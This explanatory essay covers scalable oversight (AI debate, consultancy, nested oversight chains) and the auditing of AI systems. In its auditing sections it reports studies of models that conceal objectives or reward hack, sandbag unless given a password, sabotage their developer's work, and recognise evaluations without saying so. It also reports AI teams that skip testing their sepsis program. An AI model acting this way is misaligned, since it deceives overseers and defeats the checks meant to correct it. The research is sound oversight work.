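Teams of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) can behave similarly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program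 could do both, so the agents had to choose what to sacrifice.

With three of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught far fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they discovered it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

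Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether they were dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, or the manager. Instructing reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for that safety. Naming one coder as *safety lead*, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any part of it, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Combining the lead with a written safety specification from the manager raised it by 32 points and was the most reliable remedy across models.

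A second task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, gave weaker support. Teams again did worse, but the three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and a safety lead without the written specification made little difference. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models. Because they assigned the team structures at random, they can say that a safety lead caused the improvement on the sepsis task. Diffused responsibility is a less certain explanation for that effect, since testing and fixing were not randomly assigned.

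The parallel with people is closest when work falls between jobs. Each coder could finish its own part of the program properly while nobody checked what the parts did together. Similarly, in the invented hospital, an engineer and a radiologist each assumed that the other was guarding against missed bleeds. In both cases, it would help to give one member of the group the task of following the result from beginning to end and the power to change it.

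The parallel is much weaker for social loafing. People loaf when they share the same task and their own contribution seems invisible or unnecessary. The coders had different tasks, and the researchers point out that staying within an assigned task can be a sensible way to follow instructions rather than a drop in effort. One sentence in its instructions may be enough to make an agent start checking the whole program. Telling pilots that they were accountable was not enough, though, and a hospital that names a safety lead will also have to give that person time to do the job.

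## Judging systems that know more than the judge

Overseers of the most capable AI systems often cannot check an answer by working it out themselves, the way a senior radiologist who doubts a colleague's report can read the scan herself. For example, a language model may produce a long proof, or a diagnosis based on hundreds of studies, and the person who has to accept or reject it may be unable to reach the right answer alone.

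*Scalable oversight* covers methods that let people or weaker models supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In many proposed methods, AI helps the overseer, who then judges arguments about the answer. Judging these arguments ought to take less knowledge than finding the answer.

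### One adviser or two

In *consultancy*, a single AI argues for one answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) assigns an AI consultant one of two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. The consultant makes its case, the judge asks questions, and after a fixed number of rounds the judge picks an answer. The consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with the consultant will be right half the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

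*Debate* adds a second AI that argues for the opposite answer. Both debaters make their case in each round, and the judge decides after the last round. Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose one debater tells the judge, a radiologist, that a bright strip on a scan is an old calcium deposit. The other can reply that last month's scan shows no strip there. The radiologist can settle this point by opening last month's scan, without trusting either debater.

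Most people who use AI at work have only one adviser. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this arrangement, in which a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, is a consultancy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people learn whether to trust such an adviser. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants consistently argued for the right answer and others for the wrong one.

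When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Arguing for the truth gave an assistant an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Five conversations are not many, but more would hardly help someone who never finds out which advice was wrong.

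### Missing information and missing ability

If a radiologist lacks information because she hasn't seen last month's scan, an AI adviser can solve the problem by producing it. A hospital manager who has both that scan and the current one, but doesn't know how to use them, would have to learn some radiology or take the adviser's word.

A gap in information is easier to create in a laboratory, and most early debate experiments did so by giving the debaters a text and hiding it from the judge. Kenton and colleagues recount that short debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate in two experiments in 2022. In 2023, debates between skilled people did help, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) then found that debates between AI models made judges more accurate. The debaters could quote the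 hidden text, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine, so a judge could rely on a quotation without trusting the debater.

Bowman and colleagues had meanwhile got an encouraging result with a simpler method. People who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

Kenton and colleagues examined both deficits, using nine sets of questions and AI models as judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. When they couldn't see the source text, they were also more accurate with debate than without help. But in mathematics, coding and logic, where judges and debaters had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over judging alone. Judges who could read the source text did at least as well as those who relied on a debate about it.

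When the AI consultant could choose its answer, judges believed it equally often whether the answer was right or wrong. When a second AI argued against the answer, judges accepted right answers slightly less often and wrong answers much less often. The opposing arguments seem to have given weak judges some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### People judging debates about unfamiliar technology

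*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on human judges as well as AI models. The 507 human judges answered questions about ten scientific and technical developments that few non-specialists follow, such as nuclear fusion and printing human organs.

Each topic had a pair of general statements, one true and one false, and ten pairs of narrower ones. One topic was exascale computing, which means performing a billion billion calculations per second. The general pair was about whether such computers exist yet. One narrower pair was about a computer called Frontier. The true statement was that in 2022 it became the first public exascale computer, and the false one was that it became the first public petascale computer, which would be a thousand times slower.

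Participants first chose between the general statements, which showed whether they began with a true or a false picture of the topic. The researchers kept these two groups roughly equal in size. Participants then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Next, some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Each copy spoke three times, in no more than 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. Finally, everyone chose again, so the researchers could tell whether participants who were right at the end had already been right at the start.

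| What participants did | Right before | Right after | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

Debate moved 19 of the 92 people from the wrong answer to the right one and four from the right answer to the wrong one. Consultancy moved 16 people to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, while raising confidence more than debate did. The improvement from debate was statistically significant, but the smaller improvement on related questions was not, so it remains uncertain whether people learned about the topic or only about the statement under debate.

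Debate helped the people who read it, but they had started out doing worse than guessing, which left them plenty of room to improve. With 92 people, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than tossing a coin. Those who began with a false picture of the topic improved from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

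Judges who were more confident after a debate were somewhat more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included participants from the group experiments, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. About one in four verdicts had a confidence of at least 85, and 75% of those were correct. An organisation could therefore let judges settle the cases they feel sure about and pass the others to a specialist, though a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

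### Panels of judges

Another way to get more out of weak judges is to combine them. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and worked out how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

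If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Voting therefore raises accuracy from 58% to 62% when *p* = 0.58, but lowers it from 45% to 43% when *p* = 0.45. For voting to help, the judges must already know enough, or learn enough from the debate, to be right more than half the time.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. When groups of people discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person discussed the debate with two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

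Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, which started out knowing much more than the human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90% after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79% after debates, a drop that could be chance, and from 84% to 77% after consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts from their training. Asking GPT-5.2 directly would have produced more correct answers to these questions than using the human judges.

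To study models that start out wrong, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general belief. Panels that mixed these judges with correctly instructed ones were not significantly more accurate with seven members than with three. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to agree lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, and in panels of identical models they did so more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%).

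Panels of seven that mixed several models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. This fits the earlier evidence that correlated errors limit what a panel can add. But the members of the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the mix of models may not explain the whole effect.

### When a second adviser helps

Whether debate helps an AI judge may depend on how the judge uses the second argument. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic, which could agree or disagree, commented on the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the entire problem, so its only disadvantage was that it was less capable. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

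The judges' score, macro-F1, combines how well a judge identifies correct solutions with how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. One of these judges, a small OpenAI model, did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. Human inspectors can also check less when a reliable colleague has inspected first.

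Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not produce the same benefit. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in each of the five pairings, so the results can't show which matters more.

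Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that advisers should compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a method in which two AI consultants who disagree look for the exact point on which their disagreement depends, and either may change its answer. The judge then reads the whole conversation. The researchers tested this on 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which one consultant was right and the other wrong.

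| Who decides, and with what help | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Weak judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Weak judge after hearing two consultants separately | 57.0% |
| Weak judge after the consultants try to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant, with no judge | 64.6% |

Choosing at random between the two consultants' answers would have been right 50% of the time, so the debates narrowed the choice to two answers but gave the judges almost no help in choosing between them. Having the consultants resolve their disagreement worked better, but the judges contributed little. The consultants reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607, whether it was right or wrong. On average, the judges did slightly worse than they would have by trusting the better consultant.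 The method also assumes that both consultants are honest, and stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with this method.

Debate beat consultancy in the work of Kenton and colleagues, among Carro's human judges and in three of Elasky's pairings, but Jiang's judges did better with two consultants than with a debate. These results differ partly because "consultancy" meant different things. In Kenton's main tests and Carro's experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Elasky's consultant defended its own solution. Jiang's judges heard two consultants with opposite answers, which is close to a debate without rebuttals, and Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals add little.

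The judges also differed in what they could check. Jiang's judges, who got only a fifth of the questions right on their own, probably couldn't test much of what the debaters claimed. Carro's participants knew little about the topics but could use ordinary knowledge. In a debate about supersonic aircraft, for example, one AI pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and many people have heard of Concorde. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. This is plausible but tentative, since none of these experiments varied the gap in ability while holding everything else constant. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank such methods for AI agents in practical use.

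### Chains of AI overseers

If people can't judge the strongest AI system directly, they might oversee a system slightly stronger than themselves, which could then oversee a stronger one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one such scheme, recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences help train more capable models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculated how often such a chain would succeed.

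They used Elo scores, which chess players use to predict who will win. If the overseer has score *G* and the system it oversees has score *H*, then:

P(overseer succeeds) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind has a 9% chance.

Engels and colleagues gave each model a general capability score, taken from a website where people vote on models' answers, and separate scores for its skill in four oversight games. The games were a debate in which a judge had to find the truth; the party game Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent; a search for planted faults in computer code; and a simulation in which one model monitored another. They assumed that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with general capability, and finally levels off. The slope of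 the line shows how much a model's skill in a role, such as judge or debater, improves as its general capability increases. In the main debate test, more capable models were better judges but no better debaters.

*Nested scalable oversight* divides a large gap in general capability into equal steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

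Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for finding faults in code and 9.4% for the simulation, given a gap of 400 general points and the best number of steps for each game. The debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The games were simple and the models are now old, so these percentages are weak evidence about present systems. The effect of the number of steps on the result is more generally useful.

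Suppose that both slopes are 1, so that each additional point of general capability adds one point of skill in either role. The final system is 400 general points above the first overseer, and its score in the game is 200 points higher than the overseer's. With *n* steps, the first overseer faces a system only 400/*n* general points above it. That system is 400 − 400/*n* points weaker than the final one, so its lead in the game is:

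200 − (400 − 400/*n*) = 400/*n* − 200

Both sides gain 400/*n* points at each later step, so the lead stays the same throughout. The chance that every step succeeds is therefore:

P(*n*) = [1 + 10^((400/*n* − 200)/400)]^(−*n*)

| Steps | System's lead over its overseer | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 points | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
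| 3 | −67 points | 59% | 21% |
| 4 | −100 points | 64% | 17% |

Going from one step to two makes each step much easier, which narrowly outweighs the need to succeed twice. After that, each added step makes the others only a little easier and adds another chance to fail. However small the steps, the overseer's advantage cannot exceed 200 points, which corresponds to a 76% chance of success per step. With ten steps, the whole chain would succeed only 3.5% of the time.

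More steps help a lot when overseeing is much easier than evading oversight. If the general gap were 1,000 points and the system's lead in the game were still 200, an overseer would have an 800-point advantage over a system of equal general capability. One step would still succeed 24% of the time, but five would succeed 86% of the time. An organisation therefore needs to measure how good AI overseers are at overseeing before it can decide how many to put in a chain.

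The calculation treats the steps as independent, the same assumption that caused trouble for layers of human checkers. It also places the human overseer only at the bottom of the chain. An overseer who has judged the first model well knows something about it but has no direct evidence about the last one.

### What a human judge still needs to know

The radiologist who hears two AI systems argue over a bright strip can know less than they do, but she must be able to test the claim on which the dispute depends, by comparing the strip with an older scan or judging whether it is too bright to be blood. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Neither rate is likely to be low for someone who doesn't understand the task.

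If a judge can test the decisive claim in 60% of disputes, gets 95% of those right, and guesses in the rest with a 50% chance of being right, her overall accuracy is 77%. If training lets her test the decisive claim in 80% of disputes, her accuracy rises to 86%. More eloquent debaters would improve her accuracy only if they reduced disputes to claims she can test.

The radiologist also has to know the task because her advisers may miss the same mistake. If the bleed-detection tool and an AI critic both overlook a thin strip of blood, she will have no dispute to judge and will find the bleed only by reading the scan herself. When Jiang's consultants agreed on a wrong answer, the weak judge almost never rejected it.

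Knowledge of how a system has performed can replace some of this knowledge of the task. A hospital manager who can't read a scan could reasonably accept an AI system's diagnoses after seeing that it was right in 990 of the last 1,000 confirmed cases. But the participants in the study by Jones and colleagues learned whom to trust only when someone gave them the correct answers. The manager has to get those answers from people who can diagnose the patients without the AI system. The track record may also be a poor guide when the hospital starts to treat a different kind of patient.

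## Auditors: how much access and expertise an audit needs

A hospital manager who can't read scans may trust a bleed-detection tool with a good track record, and an outside auditor can check whether that record is sound. But the auditor usually knows less about head scans than the radiologists do, and less about the tool than the company that made it. How much an audit can establish depends on what the hospital and the company let the auditor see, and on whether the auditor can understand it.

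### Auditing the tool and auditing the controls

An auditor can examine the AI system itself or the *controls* around it, meaning the procedures that should prevent or catch its failures. To audit the bleed-detection tool, the auditor could run it on 500 scans with confirmed diagnoses and count the errors for each type of bleed. This requires statistics, skill in designing tests, and a source of correct diagnoses. To audit the controls, the auditor could pick ten past software updates and look for evidence that the safety officer was told about each one and checked the tool afterwards. This requires no radiology and little knowledge of neural networks, but it does require knowing how hospitals make decisions, what records they keep, and how busy staff work around a slow procedure.

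Either audit can miss a serious problem that the other would find. The tool may be accurate now, but hospital staff would never notice if it got worse. Staff may also follow all the hospital's procedures while the tool misses thin bleeds, which the procedures don't cover.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term *abstraction error* for drawing conclusions about a whole organisation from a sound test of one part. An AI company might offer its best-behaved product for audit while its own staff use a riskier model. The auditor might test a version with different settings from the one customers use. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, and a company with a well-protected public service may leave the model's files open to theft. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors of the most advanced AI companies to examine the companies'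 AI systems, computing hardware and how they make decisions.

### Kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. *Black-box access* lets an auditor choose inputs, run the system and study the outputs, for example by submitting scans and seeing which ones the tool flags. *White-box access* lets the auditor inspect the system's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training), watch the activity inside the network, and train the system further. *Grey-box access* provides part of this, such as the score behind each flag. *Outside-the-box access* covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, including training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests.

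Auditors may also need to talk to staff. A hospital's written policy may require radiologists to read unflagged scans promptly, but someone on the night shift is more likely to know whether they do. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, considers people the most important source of information. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026), that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

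### The case against black-box audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside audits of leading AI systems relied mainly on black-box access. They argue that this is too little, partly because a system has far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their tests can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. Auditors also can't study the parts of a system separately, so they may not know whether the language model itself refuses a dangerous request or a separate filter blocks it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

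White-box access lets an auditor search for failures more efficiently. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, then construct inputs that make the system fail. Further training can bring out dangerous abilities that the developer suppressed but did not remove. Internal evidence can also support a claim that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. If the auditor can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless conversations.

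An auditor can learn what to test from documents and data. In the earlier example of a tool that had learned to associate surgical drains with bleeding, a black-box auditor would find the fault only if they thought to compare scans with and without drains. An auditor who could look through the training scans might notice that drains appeared mostly in patients with bleeds.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. An auditor who reads every document but never runs the system could miss a fault that nobody wrote down. Black-box tests also work for any type of AI system and are easy to repeat. Treating black-box access as a minimum is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view.

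Developers worry that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could send their test programs to the developer's computers and receive only the results, so the weights stay with the developer. This is difficult because some results would allow an auditor to reconstruct the weights. Auditors could instead work at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites, under contracts that penalise leaks. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers. These answers are reasonable, but the technical ones need more development. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of secure testing by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that covered only small systems not in commercial use.

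### Looking for hidden objectives

Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether they find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. Teams of human auditors then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

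Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the same game many times. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity and for searching its training data were key to finding the objective, which supports Casper and colleagues. But Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the success rates may be inflated.

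Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test with 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to admit it. An AI investigator could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue. White-box tools helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit, but they made the investigator slightly worse on average with the models most strongly trained against confessing. The investigator often neglected useful tools, followed false leads, or saw a relevant clue without working out what it meant.

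These results suggest that more access does not automatically produce a better audit. An auditor who has the weights but doesn't know what to look for may do worse than one who asks good questions. But the results don't refute the case for deeper access. The investigator was a fairly small model, and it could not search the training data, which had helped in Anthropic's experiment. The best black-box tool also required the target to continue raw text outside the usual chat format, which a commercial service may not allow.

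*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at AISI, reports a more sceptical result. A model sandbags when it conceals how capable it is, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine some of their internal activity, but it could not train the models.

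The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed a sandbagging model and wrongly accused all three harmless ones. The first team had given the harmless models odd habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two of the five right, still slightly worse than guessing.

Training was more useful for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on a single worked example from the relevant test restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging. The experiment involved one team of auditors and models built to fool them, so it can't show how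 often real audits fail.

### AI assistance for auditors

An auditor can also use AI to search more widely. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

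Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had left clear evidence in individual conversations, but it didn't show up in the agent's overall summaries and average scores. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A safety officer who sees only monthly totals can miss individual incidents for the same reason. However, the saboteurs made no attempt to hide, and the researcher normally does this job at Anthropic, so he was a reviewer rather than an independent auditor.

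Auditors who rely on AI can show automation bias, just as operators can, and less experienced people may accept the AI's conclusions without checking them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 71 students tried to make an AI shopping assistant fail, spending 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without. The AI suggested attacks, identified failures and drafted reports. With its help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. The AI reported a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, although only 51 of the attacks succeeded by the researchers' measure. In 264 of those 275 exchanges, the students recorded the same type of failure as the AI.

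The way an AI auditor is set up can also change its findings. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used AI auditors to measure how readily coding models cheated on impossible tasks, on a scale from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and model, giving the auditor records of the model's earlier behaviour raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1. Much of that increase appeared even when the auditor received only a short description of the test that had produced the records. In another pairing, giving the auditor some real software as inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Someone who reads that a model "rarely cheats" therefore needs to know how the auditor looked for cheating.

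### Models that recognise a test

If a model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does, an audit may not show how it behaves in use. A language model can pick up clues about its situation, unlike a simple image classifier, which gives the same scan the same score whoever submits it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's pre-release tests of models indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

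Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed evidence. In one experiment, changing models' awareness of being tested affected their safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. In another, adding or removing a model's explicit remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers 37 models and reports that different measures of test recognition were mostly unrelated, so an auditor can't rule it out with a single check.

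Models may also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's identity. The average effects were small, but models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously. Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect scrutiny. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that reading random samples of real use doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. An auditor probably needs samples of real use to see ordinary behaviour and tests to explore situations that haven't yet occurred.

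### Four levels of assurance

Two audits of the same system can justify very different conclusions, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI companies.

| Level | Time and access | What a good result supports | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and a few internal documents | Standard tests found no glaring problem in one system | Abilities that only skilled probing reveals; differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
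| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews | The company's tests hold up, and it followed its procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment; secret training of models |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Major undisclosed training or misrepresentation is unlikely | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
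| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | The company is complying even if it has tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An auditor who spent three weeks submitting scans to the bleed-detection tool would be working at roughly the first level. The auditor's report could support a claim about the tool's accuracy on those scans, but not about how the hospital handles updates.

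Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for these companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered the two highest levels infeasible as of January 2026. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. A large AI company could easily afford the lower levels, but a hospital with dozens of AI tools could not afford even an AAL-1 audit for each one.

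The levels would be useful mainly for showing what an audit did not cover. But the public may hear only that a company has passed an audit, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

### How much testing is enough

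Financial auditors have a formula for deciding how much to test, called the *audit risk model*:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

*Inherent risk* is the chance that a serious error arises. *Control risk* is the chance that the organisation's own controls fail to prevent or correct it, and *detection risk* is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor estimates the first two, decides how much overall risk is acceptable, and uses these judgements to work out how thorough the tests have to be.

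Suppose the bleed-detection tool has a 40% chance of developing a serious fault in a year, and the hospital's controls miss half of such faults. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor can miss at most 25% of the faults that get past the controls, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the controls missed only 20% of faults, the auditor could miss 62.5% and still meet the target. Knowledge of the controls can therefore replace some testing of the tool, if the auditor has checked that the controls work.

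Multiplying these separate estimates assumes that the auditor's misses are independent of the hospital's. Suppose half of the faults are obvious and half are subtle. The controls miss 20% of the obvious faults and 80% of the subtle ones, and the auditor misses 5% and 45%. The averages are still 50% and 25%, but most faults that reach the auditor are subtle, and the auditor misses 37% of those that reach it, which raises the overall risk from 5% to 7.4%. The difference could be larger if the auditor took the correct diagnoses from the hospital's own reports.

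### Relying on an expert

The obvious remedy is to get diagnoses from a radiologist who doesn't work for the hospital. Financial auditors often need this kind of help, for example to value a building or estimate oil reserves. When they hire an expert in a field other than accounting or auditing, the international standard ISA 620 requires them to know enough about that field to decide what the expert should do and to judge whether the work is adequate for the audit. They must also consider whether the expert is competent and objective, and whether the findings, methods, assumptions and data are reasonable. The auditor remains responsible for the conclusion.

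An auditor of the bleed-detection tool could follow the same rule without learning to read scans. The auditor would have to know that thin bleeds are easy to miss, ask for enough of them in the test, and make sure the radiologist doesn't see the tool's output before giving a diagnosis. The auditor should also ask how the radiologist handled doubtful scans. An auditor who didn't know thin bleeds were a problem might accept a set of carefully diagnosed scans that included hardly any.

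Chiodo sets a more demanding standard for audits of AI companies. He told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because it can't audit the work of a role it lacks. His standard is compatible with ISA 620 if it applies to the team as a whole. The lead auditor must then know which specialities are missing, without having to master them all. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect lead auditors to bring in specialists.

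Finding those specialists quickly enough is a separate problem. Krywko reports that auditing methods are developing more slowly than the systems they are meant to test, and that no standard defines a rigorous audit. An audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and they want automatic monitoring between full audits.

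In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. This would help auditors keep up, but Chiodo expects them to make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise the company. They might also adopt its assumptions about which failures are worth looking for. To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

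## Regulators: relying on knowledge that others hold

A regulator may be responsible for thousands of AI systems and can examine only a few closely. For the rest, it depends on evidence from the companies that make the systems, the organisations that use them, and the auditors they hire. All of them know more about a particular system than the regulator does, and many would lose money if that system were taken off the market.

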